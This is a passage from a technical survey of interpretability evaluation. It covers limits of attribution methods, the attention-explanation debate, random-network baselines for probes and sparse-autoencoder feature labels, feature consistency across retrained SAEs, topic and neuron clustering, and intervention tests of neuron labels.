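A coin flip also achieves 1, so the attribution isn't guaranteed to do better than chance. The proof keeps the desired behaviour near **x** and changes the model elsewhere to give the attribution any chosen value.

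The theorem assumes that the variable can take a continuous range of values around **x**, and that the baseline includes values outside the small range. It also assumes that the possible models include ones that combine the local behaviour with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Linear models don't, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly. The plain gradient is not complete, and it answers the question for sufficiently small changes.

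A worst-case theorem might matter little for trained networks in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising a variable would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the variable at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost every case. Gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

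The researchers recommend asking a precise question and running the model many times to answer it. For example, if the output can't change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model is sensitive to ten pixels where a watermark might appear. The check would find a sensitivity of the specified size more than 90% of the time and give no false alarms.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related result for correlated inputs. Equally accurate models can rely on different inputs from a correlated pair, so no complete ranking of the inputs by importance can be both faithful to each model and stable across them.

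### The dispute over attention

Language researchers had a similar argument about attention. In the networks they argued about, an attention layer gives each word in a text a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The network bases its answer on the weighted average of the words' representations. It was natural to colour the words by weight and treat the result as the reason for the answer.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, for tasks such as judging film reviews and answering questions. They first compared the ranking of words by attention with the ranking by gradient. On a scale where 1 means the same order, the correlation was about 0.37 for one set of film reviews and about 0.1 for telling hockey posts from baseball posts. They then shuffled the attention weights among the words, which often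 barely changed the prediction. Finally, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that gave nearly the same prediction. In one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the new ones emphasized "was", and the network's output was 0.01 in both cases.

The likely cause is that a recurrent network mixes information from the whole text into its representation of each word, so a high weight on "waste" is not necessarily a high weight on what that word contributed. In simpler networks without this mixing, the correlation between attention weights and gradients was about 0.65 for film reviews. Some recurrent networks were also exceptions. When one predicted that a patient had diabetes, its answer depended on a few telling words and changed when attention was moved away from them. Jain and Wallace warn against using attention to build "just-so stories"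 about which words were responsible.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one means by explanation, and that a fair test has to involve the whole model. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights for one text at a time while leaving the rest of the network alone. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four other tests. The first replaces the learned weights with equal ones, since attention can't explain much if a network does just as well without it. The second measures how much the weights normally vary between training runs. The third trains whole networks to use misleading weights, and the fourth puts weights from one network into a simple diagnostic model. Misleading weights did worse in the diagnostic model than learned ones, which suggests that the learned weights carry information about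 the words.

The two results are compatible. Different attention weights can lead to the same answer, so highlighting the words with high weights doesn't show that the network needed them. But this doesn't prove that the actual weights were meaningless, and Jain and Wallace acknowledged that one answer may have several valid explanations. Four years later, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) described the debate as unlikely to end soon.

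### From maps to labels

Like a saliency map, a label can persuade people because it matches what they expect. People expect a language model to have a concept of deception, just as they expected a classifier to base its answer on the bird, so a label that mentions deception seems right before anyone has tested it. Madsen and colleagues see the same pattern in images made to excite a neuron, and describe the field as alternating between proposing explanations and debunking them.

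The experiment with the hospital tag suggests how a wrong label could survive. Suppose a component responds to the tag, and the tag appears only on X-rays of young children. All its top-activating examples would show small hands, and someone who didn't know about the tag might label it "hand X-rays of young children". More examples from the same hospital would support the label. Only an X-ray of an adult hand with the tag, or of a young child's hand without it, could expose the mistake. The false alarms in that experiment are a reason to also test explanations in cases where they should fail. One way is to shuffle labels among features, and researchers have also borrowed the idea of randomizing the network to test SAEs.

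Labels are easier to test than saliency maps in one respect. A saliency map explains a single decision, and usually nobody knows what the correct map would be. A label makes a general claim about a component, so it predicts the component's activation on any new input, and anyone can check that prediction by running the network. This is close to the repeated querying that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Their theorem is about attributions of a particular form, so it doesn't rule this out. But a label based on ten examples has to hold for millions, whereas a map has to be right about only one image.

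Randomization is also harder to apply to labels than to saliency maps. After randomizing a classifier, Adebayo and colleagues could make a new map of the same photograph and compare it with the original map pixel by pixel. A feature from an SAE trained on one network has no counterpart in an SAE trained on a randomized copy, so researchers have to compare whole collections of labels and their scores.

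## Comparing labels against random networks and random features

An explainer writes a label for every component it receives, whether or not the component means anything. To find out how well labels score when there is nothing learned to describe, researchers can run the whole procedure on, for example, a network with random weights. These scores are a random baseline.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

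In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotional situations. The mistake was to test many places separately without correcting for the number of tests. If each of 50,000 tests has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm (invented numbers), about 50 of them will give false alarms.

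*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that returns an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Méloux and colleagues produced one by running 300 sentences from film reviews through a copy of BERT with random weights. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove these correlations, as it would have removed the apparent brain activity in the scan of a dead salmon that gave the term its name.

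Méloux and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a layer's activations, to detect sentiment in a trained BERT model. On 1,000 sentences, the probes did far better than guessing at every layer. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, although the difference came closer to significance in the later layers. Probes can detect sentiment in a random network because it still receives the words of the sentence, and a probe can learn which words go with praise.

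Méloux and colleagues argue that researchers should treat an interpretation as a statistical estimate. It comes from a limited sample, so it has a margin of error, and it needs to be tested against explicit alternatives. In their test, a researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B randomized ones, and calculates

p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

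With 20 randomized networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The choice of which weights to randomize determines what the test can show. Randomizing every weight tests whether training made any difference. One can instead keep the learned embeddings, the vectors that a model first substitutes for its input tokens, and randomize only the layers after them. Méloux and colleagues did this with Pythia-160M, using probes that predict the latitude and longitude of a named place. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and the figure fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so by the end of the network, but much of the geographic information was already in the embeddings.

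### Labels from networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo and colleagues had already tested saliency maps by randomizing the network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did the same for SAE labels. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of each:

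- **Fully randomized:** random numbers replace all the weights, including the embeddings, with the same mean and variance as the originals.
- **Randomized except for embeddings:** the model keeps its learned embeddings, and everything else is random.
- **Untrained:** the model as it was before its first training step.
- **Noise control:** the trained model, but with fresh random noise in place of the embedding every time a token occurs.

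Llama 3.1 70B then wrote and scored labels for 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE, mostly with fuzzing tests. In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The pattern was similar for detection scores and for SAEs trained on ten times as much text. An SAE with a very small dictionary and only four features active at a time reconstructed Pythia-1B's activations much less accurately than the standard SAE did, but its labels scored about as well.

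A random network can produce features that are easy to label because each token still has a fixed embedding. The word "papers" always enters the network as the same vector, which remains distinguishable from other tokens' vectors after passing through the random layers. An SAE can therefore learn a feature that is active only on "papers". Every top-activating example given to the explainer then contains that word, and a scorer given the word as a label can pass the fuzzing test. In the noise control, "papers" has a different vector each time it appears, so no feature can respond to it consistently.

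Heap and colleagues give a simple argument for why random layers might preserve such structure. Suppose that **x** = **Dz**, where **z** is a long list of properties, most of them zero for any one token, and the columns of **D** are the properties' directions. A layer that multiplies its input by random weights **W** outputs

**Wx** = (**WD**)**z**

The directions have changed from **D** to **WD**, but **z** is the same, so an SAE may still be able to recover it. Real layers do more than multiply, and in small experiments with a non-linear step, random networks seemed to make their inputs easier to describe with a few active features, even when the inputs were pure noise. Heap and colleagues do not determine how much of their result comes from structure in the text and how much from structure that random layers add.

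The features of trained and random networks do differ in how many tokens they respond to. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy,

H = −Σₜ pₜ ln pₜ

where pₜ is the share of a feature's activation, across its top examples, that falls on token t. A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.4. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random networks it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

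Entropy also helps explain why the average scores are so similar. In the random networks, features that responded to a wider variety of tokens tended to have worse labels, but the trained network had some that responded to many tokens and still had high-scoring labels. An average over 100 features hides this difference because single-token features score well in both kinds of network.

Random and trained networks don't always score alike. Bricken and colleagues found a clear gap in label scores between trained and random one-layer models. The gap was also wider in the smallest Pythia models than in the largest. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is related to dictionary size, which grew with the model in their experiments, because features in a larger dictionary can be more specific. They also cite a study of chess-playing networks in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in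 trained networks than in random ones. Concepts in text, such as "serendipitous", each occur rarely, but a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare, so an SAE can't rely on sparse input to find it.

### Empty labels or true ones

These results could mean that the labels are uninformative and that a language model can write something plausible about any feature. They could also mean that the labels are true but describe patterns that were already in the text before the network processed it.

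Heap and colleagues published a few randomly chosen features from each network. One feature of an untrained model was active on "papers" in all the top passages shown, and its label correctly named that word. A feature of a fully randomized model was active on "Stark", in passages about an orchestra in Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark. The explainer invented a meaning for this feature, labeling it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. The trained model also had bad labels. For example, the explainer described one of its features as responding to punctuation and grammatical elements, although the top passages activated it on pieces of computer code such as "JDK".

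The scores support the second reading. If most of the labels from random networks had been empty, scorers could not have used them to pick out the right words, and the scores would have been near chance, as they were for the noise control. The control's tests probably contained similar cues, so it is also less likely that scorers relied on the number or position of the marks, a known weakness of some fuzzing tests.

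A label can therefore be right about when a feature is active without describing anything that the network learned. This matters little for finding the word "papers" in a text, but it matters a lot for a label such as "deception", because a feature that responds only to the word "deceive" would miss most deception and would be active in many honest discussions of it. Comparing the label's score with that of a list of the feature's most common tokens would help to show whether the feature responds to the concept or only to particular words.

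### SAEs with random parts

A network with random weights tests whether label scores depend on what the model has learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the scores depend on what the SAE has learned. They kept the trained language model and fixed parts of the SAE at random values. An SAE has an encoder, which determines how active each feature is on an input, and a decoder, which contains the features' directions. The researchers trained three restricted versions:

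- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start at random and can move only a limited distance. Their cosine similarity to the starting direction, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, must stay at 0.8 or more.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine when a feature is active are random. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

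GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features from each SAE, then used the labels to judge which of 100 passages activated them. Its judgements were correct 90% of the time for a fully trained SAE on Gemma-2-2B and 87% to 88% of the time for the soft-frozen version. Labels from the restricted SAEs included "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

The next table compares the same SAEs on three other common measures. "Variance explained" is how well the SAE rebuilds the model's activations. "Finding a concept" is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the feature most related to a concept, such as positive sentiment. Guessing would score 0.5. "Editing a fact" is how well changing features can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others.

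| SAE | Variance explained | Finding a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better at rebuilding activations in all 30 comparisons, at finding concepts in 21 of them, and at editing facts in 20. Training usually helps, but often by a small margin.

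The soft-frozen SAE is less random than it sounds. A direction **d** with a similarity of exactly 0.8 to its random start **r** has the form

**d** = 0.8**r** + 0.6**u**

where **u** can be any direction perpendicular to **r**. Training can choose **u** freely, so a feature can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a meaningful direction, whereas two random directions in this layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any feature's starting point being within 0.8 of a given direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out a close match, but not a partial one.

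The encoder of the soft-frozen SAE can also learn. Because label scores depend only on when a feature is active, the frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for labels, and it did much worse. Only about 30% of its features had labels that were right more than 70% of the time. That is still a substantial share for features whose activity depends on random weights, and annotators similarly found coherent patterns for random directions in BERT.

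### Recovering features that are known to exist

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each input from about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

In the more realistic version, some true features were thousands of times as common as others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and almost all of those were among the most common. At these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, so an SAE can rebuild much of the input without finding the rest.

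The fourth design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of features active on every input. It recovered 43% of the true features. In an easier version of the test, where all features were equally common, it recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. On real activations from Gemma, however, the gap between the restricted and fully trained versions was about the same for TopK as for the other designs.

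The test shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct features. However, the recovery rates may not apply to language models, because their features are unlikely to occur independently. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

### Training the SAE again

If an SAE finds features that belong to the model, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one, and counted a pair as shared if the two features' encoder weights and directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two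 larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When they compared nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in the other eight.

Features that more SAEs shared had better labels on average, but some unshared features also had labels that scored well. One was labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", with a detection score of 0.865. That feature's partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a label about characters inside longer words.

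Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, report a more encouraging result for Pythia-160M. Matched features in their TopK SAEs had an average similarity of about 0.80. But they chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, and their dictionaries were half the size of those Paulo and Belrose used for the same model. Many pairs could also have fallen below 0.7 despite the high average.

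Consistency depended strongly on how often a feature was active. Average similarity was 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most common. Song and colleagues also had a language model rate, from 1 to 10, how well the labels of matched features agreed. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and the least similar pairs averaged 1.7. Labels for rare concepts are therefore the most likely to depend on which SAE a researcher trained.

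A feature that doesn't reappear in another SAE can still be correct. In one of Song and colleagues' artificial tests, the SAEs had twice as many features as there were true ones. The true features had an average similarity of 0.95 with their learned counterparts, but the features of two SAEs had an average similarity of only 0.77 with each other. Several learned features could match the same true one, and each SAE learned a different selection of them.

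Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The unstable features contributed less to the model's predictions. Removing them had little effect, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. Their labels were also more often about spelling and punctuation, and 39% of those labels contained the word "substring", compared with 11% of the labels for stable features.

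The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but as a group they covered much the same region of activation space in every SAE. Different SAEs can describe such a region using different directions, just as two surveyors can map the same field using different axes, one north and east, the other north-east and north-west. A label in such a region therefore describes a direction that one SAE happened to learn.

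The studies disagree about which design is most consistent. Paulo and Belrose, as well as Gerasimov and colleagues, found an older design, which penalizes total activation, more consistent than TopK. Song and colleagues found the opposite. Their version of the older design had many rarely active features, which lowered its average consistency.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Some of these had high detection scores, but the share of stable features fell sharply. Retraining the SAEs therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one when label scores did not. The random network's labels could still be correct, because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and each SAE had 16,384 features, so different SAEs may have learned features for different words. Stability also doesn't confirm a label, since an explainer can misdescribe a feature that all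 96 SAEs contain.

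## Labels on clusters

A group of components may be better to label than any of its members, because SAE features that are unstable individually can be reproducible as a group. Researchers find groups with a clustering algorithm, which puts similar or strongly connected items together. A person or a language model then reads a few members of each cluster and names it. Many clustering algorithms return as many clusters as the user asks for, whatever the data look like, so the existence of a cluster is not evidence of a real division.

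### Naming topics in text

The best-tested cluster labels come from topic models, which political scientists and other scholars use to summarise large collections of documents. A topic model learns a fixed number of topics. Each topic gives every word a probability, and each document is a mixture of topics. The model doesn't name the topics, so users read each topic's most probable words and choose a name. If the words are "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting", the name might be "art".

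In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) introduced a test called word intrusion, which measures whether people see a topic's most probable words as belonging together. They took the five most probable words of a topic and added an intruder that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. They then shuffled the words and asked eight people to pick the one that didn't belong. In one of their illustrations, the words are "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig" and "cow", and most people pick "apple". With "car", "teacher", "platypus", "agile", "blue" and "Zaire", people have to guess, with a one in six chance of being right.

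A topic's score is the share of people who find the real intruder, so if six of the eight pick "apple", the score is 0.75. One topic from New York Times articles contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people chose "taxis", which was not the intruder but a word the model had assigned to the topic. Someone naming this topic could easily have ignored "taxis" and written "politics".

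Researchers had usually judged topic models by how well they predicted the words of new documents. Chang and colleagues compared three models on newspaper and Wikipedia articles, and the correlated topic model usually predicted best. With 150 topics, it ranked the words that occurred in new Wikipedia articles 852nd on average in its list of words from most to least likely, while latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), an older model, ranked them 930th. But people found the intruders least often in the correlated model's topics. Across all the models, those that predicted better tended to have less coherent topics. Part of the correlated model's low score may come from the test, because the model learns related topics and an intruder from a related topic is harder to spot.

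A second test checked whether topics fit particular documents. People read the title and first sentences of an article and saw four topics, three of which the model had assigned to the article. Their judgments matched LDA's assignments for the article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, but not for the article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce.

Neither test uses the cluster's name. "Animals", "mammals" and "farm animals" all fit the dog, the cat and the rest, and none of them fits "apple", so that intruder can't help choose between the names. A sparrow or a lion would help more, but an intruder from an unrelated topic is seldom so similar to the cluster's members. Random inactive passages have the same weakness in tests of feature labels.

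### Automatic coherence scores

Asking people is slow, so the field moved to automatic scores. The standard one, normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), measures how much more often two words occur near each other than they would by chance:

NPMI = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] / −log P(a, b)

P(a) and P(b) are the shares of short stretches of text that contain word a and word b, and P(a, b) is the share that contains both. If two words are independent and each occurs in 1% of stretches, they occur together in 0.01% and the NPMI is 0. If they occur together in 0.1%, ten times as often, it is 0.33. A topic's score combines the values for all pairs of its top words.

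Earlier studies found that NPMI agreed fairly well with human judgements of older topic models such as LDA. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 40 papers on newer topic models that use neural networks. All 40 claimed more coherent topics, but none had systematically asked people to judge the topics.

Hoyle and colleagues then compared LDA with two neural models, with at least 15 people judging each topic. D-VAE, one of the neural models, clearly had the highest NPMI score. People were somewhat better at finding intruders in D-VAE's topics but gave LDA's topics higher ratings. In simulated comparisons between sets of topics, 19% to 48% of the significant differences in automatic scores matched no meaningful difference in human scores, depending on the automatic score and the human task.

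Automatic scores favoured obscure topics. People knew the words in LDA's topics over 90% of the time, but those in D-VAE's only 70%. Leaving out answers from people who didn't know the words raised D-VAE's human scores, but the automatic scores still exaggerated the differences between models.

A good topic can also score badly in human tests. One topic's top words were "bedroom", "room", "bath", "taxes", "year", "market", "listed", "kitchen", "broker" and "weeks". Only 23% of people found the intruder, compared with 17% expected from guessing. But the words come from the property listings in the New York Times, and anyone who knew the newspaper could have named the topic. A low intrusion score may therefore reflect what the judges know. A name based on the word list alone, such as "homes", would also miss what the documents have in common.

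### Clusters of neurons

Researchers can cluster neurons by treating a network as a graph, a set of points with links between them. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) made each neuron a point and linked neurons in neighbouring layers, setting the strength of each link to the absolute value of the weight between the two neurons. They then used spectral clustering, a standard algorithm, to look for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.

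They measured the result with the normalized cut, or n-cut. For k clusters,

n-cut = Σᵢ (strength of links leaving cluster i) / (total link strength of the neurons in cluster i)

Dividing by k gives the average share of a cluster's link strength that leads out of it. A lower share means better-separated clusters. For comparison, the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the network again.

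One experiment used ten simple networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Training included dropout, which switches off random neurons, and gradually removed 90% of the weights. When each network was divided into ten clusters, about 67% of a cluster's link strength led out of it on average, compared with 74% after the weights were shuffled. Every one of the ten networks had a lower average than all 320 of its shuffled versions. The clusters were therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but they were far from separate.

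Six large image classifiers trained on ImageNet also had better-separated clusters than nearly all of their shuffled versions. Some other networks didn't, including most of those trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Filan and colleagues tested whether clusters might reflect separate tasks by training networks to add two digits placed side by side. These networks were more clustered, relative to their shuffled versions, than networks shown the same digit twice and trained only to name it. This fits the idea that different neurons handled the two digits, but the n-cut depends only on weights, so it can't show what any cluster does.

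*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) studied what the clusters do by splitting each one by layer and comparing each part with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. A group counted as important if removing it lowered the network's accuracy. It counted as coherent if removing it lowered accuracy much more on some classes of image than on others, or if a single synthetic image could strongly activate the whole group.

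If x is a cluster's result and μ is the average for its random groups, then 2x/(x + μ) is 1 when the two are equal and higher when the cluster's is larger. These are the averages for clusters in two networks of the VGG design:

| Network and basis for clustering | Accuracy lost on removal | Uneven loss across classes | Response to one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, weights | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
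| CIFAR-10, weights | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, correlated activations | 0.93 | 0.68 | 1.33 |

On CIFAR-10, the typical cluster mattered less than a random group of neurons. Some clusters were unusually important, though, since more than expected ranked near the top of their comparison groups. The highest figure for response to one image, 1.33, is less impressive because the algorithm had grouped those neurons for being active together. The clusters based on weights are a fairer test, and their advantage on ImageNet was small.

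Damaging the clusters affected classes more evenly than damaging random groups did, so a name like "the dog neurons" would be wrong for most of the clusters, even those that are clearly not random. Hod and colleagues say their method can't identify a group's task, but recommend it for finding groups worth studying.

### Testing the name as well as the cluster

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) divided all the neurons of several Qwen2.5 language models into modules. Their algorithm sorts neurons and texts into modules at the same time, so that each module's neurons are especially active on that module's texts. A language model then summarised some of the texts that most activated each module, and these summaries led to names such as "Algorithmic Programming".

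The modules do carry information about subject matter. In a 3-billion-parameter model with ten modules, a simple classifier given only the modules' average activations identified a text's category, such as maths or coding, 74% of the time. The best other clustering method reached 73%. These results measure the grouping and would be the same if the modules had different names. The comparison also didn't include random groups of neurons, which might have done fairly well too.

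When Yu and colleagues asked for 20 modules instead of 10, "Algorithmic Programming" split into modules that included "Code Analysis & Debugging" and "Software & System Programming". They see this as evidence of a hierarchy in the model. But doubling the number of modules makes them smaller, and a language model that summarises fewer texts will probably produce narrower names, whether or not the model under study has such a hierarchy.

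*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, by Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), tests one label much more thoroughly. The researchers ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and recorded which neurons most influenced each predicted word. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would explain, then divided the resulting graph into communities of at most 128 neurons.

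A community passed the test on a prompt if removing it clearly changed the prediction, and keeping it while removing nearly all the other neurons in the same layers did not. At least one community passed in at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with about 3% for communities with shuffled members.

One community of six neurons seemed to make the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction was "essential", but without them it was "crucial". Of the 20,339 prompts on which the community passed, 99.7% ended in "an", so its effect is highly specific.

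To test sensitivity, the researchers sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an" without checking whether the community passed on them. They measured changes in the prediction using KL divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities stay the same. Removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. Keeping only ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers gave a median of 0.053. These ten were the six plus four that rank among the most influential neurons on more than a fifth of all prompts. The main exceptions were set phrases such as "to give you an example", which the model could complete without the community.

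This name applies to the group more than to its individual neurons. Removing any one of the six neurons made almost no difference, so someone testing them one at a time could have concluded that none mattered.

The other names have much less support. GPT-5.6 Terra, a language model from OpenAI, sorted 5,281 communities into classes based on up to 100 prompts for each, and put 42.3% under "common phrases". Shilov and colleagues warn that these labels may be inaccurate or too broad. The 10.3% figure doesn't depend on them.

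### Finding the intruder among passages

Researchers can also test the coherence of a single feature without naming it. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) adapted the intruder test to SAE features. A judge sees five passages of 32 tokens each. Four activate the feature at a similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. The active tokens are marked in the four, and random tokens are marked in the intruder. The judge has to find the intruder without seeing or writing a label.

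The two researchers judged 105 features of a small language model themselves. They were right 64% of the time, while guessing would have been right 20% of the time. When the passages came from the strongest activations, they were right 78% of the time. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven. Each feature had only 10 to 20 trials, so individual scores are rough. With 15 trials and a true accuracy of 64%, a feature's score would typically be off by about 12 percentage points.

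Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features much as the researchers did, with a correlation of 0.83. The researchers' scores also correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing scores and 0.48 with detection scores, which both depend on a label. Features that are easy to recognise from examples therefore tend to get labels that score well on fuzzing.

The researchers also tried a version in which all five passages activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength. If a feature meant the same thing at every strength, the odd one out would be hard to find. Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time when one of the weakest passages was mixed with four of the strongest, which suggests that many features respond to somewhat different things when weakly active. A single label would hide this. In the reverse case, with one strong passage among weak ones, the model did worse than chance, and nobody has a clear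 explanation for why the two cases differ.

A judge can also take a shortcut in the intruder test by comparing only the marked words. If a feature is active only on "papers", that word is marked in all four of its passages, and the intruder is easy to spot because its marks are on unrelated words. Features from networks with random weights often respond to single words like this, so they would probably pass too. Intruders from unrelated features also can't show whether the feature misses cases or whether other features closely resemble it.

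### What a label adds

Paulo and Belrose question the assumption that a feature needs a short verbal meaning to be interpretable. People could easily recognise which passages activate a feature but still struggle to say what those passages have in common.

When a label scores badly, an intruder score can help determine whether the problem is the label or the feature. If judges find the intruder easily, the feature is coherent and probably needs a better label. If they can't, rewriting the label is less likely to help, though judges who know more about the subject might find the intruder.

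Labels are still necessary for many purposes, such as searching millions of features or explaining a model's decision to someone else, where examples alone are impractical. But a label is riskier than the examples because it also covers inputs that nobody has looked at. Someone who reads four passages about tax fraud and writes "deception" has also made a claim about white lies, poker and spy novels, and a high intruder score provides no evidence about any of them.

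## Whether the model uses what the label names

A component can carry information that has no influence on the model's output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network in which this happens. It takes a number x, computes three neurons from it, and combines two of them:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃ = x

Neuron h₁ always equals the input, so the label "the input number" would score perfectly on any test of how well it predicts activation. But h₁ has no connection to the output, so changing it doesn't affect the output. Neuron h₃ always has the same activation as h₁, and the output depends entirely on it. Since their activations are identical, researchers have to change the neurons to find out which one matters.

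### Three ways to change a component

Researchers mostly use three kinds of intervention:

- **Ablation** removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average.
- **Steering** adds a multiple of a direction to the model's activations, to push the output towards the labelled concept or away from it.
- **Interchange intervention**, also called activation patching, runs the model on two inputs and copies the component's activation from one run into the other.

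An interchange intervention allows the most specific prediction. Suppose some neurons are labeled "years", and the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. A researcher runs the model on "The year after 2000 is", records the neurons' activations, and inserts them while the model processes the 2023 prompt. If the model gets the year from these neurons, it should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, it got the year from somewhere else. Ablation can show only that the answer got worse, which may also happen when a researcher damages something unrelated to years.

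Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that activations on ordinary text are not enough, in general, to predict such effects. Ordinary text varies the activations only in certain directions, so two models can match on all of it but respond differently when the activations are changed in another direction. In the tiny network, h₂ is zero for every input, so ordinary data cannot show that the output rises by 2 when h₂ rises by 1.

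Guo and colleagues give an example from Gemma-2-9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. They ranked SAE features by how strongly the features' activity was associated with the answer. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing the results, but they also made a broader comparison using the gradient. If an intervention changes activation i by Δᵢ, and F is the log-probability of the answer, then

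effect ≈ Σᵢ Δᵢ ∂F/∂hᵢ

Across four models, when an ablation changed the answer's probability, this formula correctly predicted the direction of the change 91% to 97% of the time. A linear fit between activity and output was right only 17% to 35% of the time. This is worse than guessing, probably because the fit used only the last token and so predicted no change for features that were inactive there.

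### The labels of GPT-2 XL

Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions to test the labels that GPT-4 had written for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. They chose six common concepts, which together covered about 80,000 labels, or 27% of the total. For each concept they wrote two tasks that GPT-2 XL could do correctly, such as these:

| Concept | Share of all labels | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
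| Numbers | 13% | The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles ( | 3.2 |
| Verbs | 9% | They play piano every day, so I believe last night they also | played |
| Locations | 4% | The capital of Canada is | Ottawa |
| Names of people | 1% | Alice didn't come because | she |
| Plurals | 0.1% | The cats ran away because | they |

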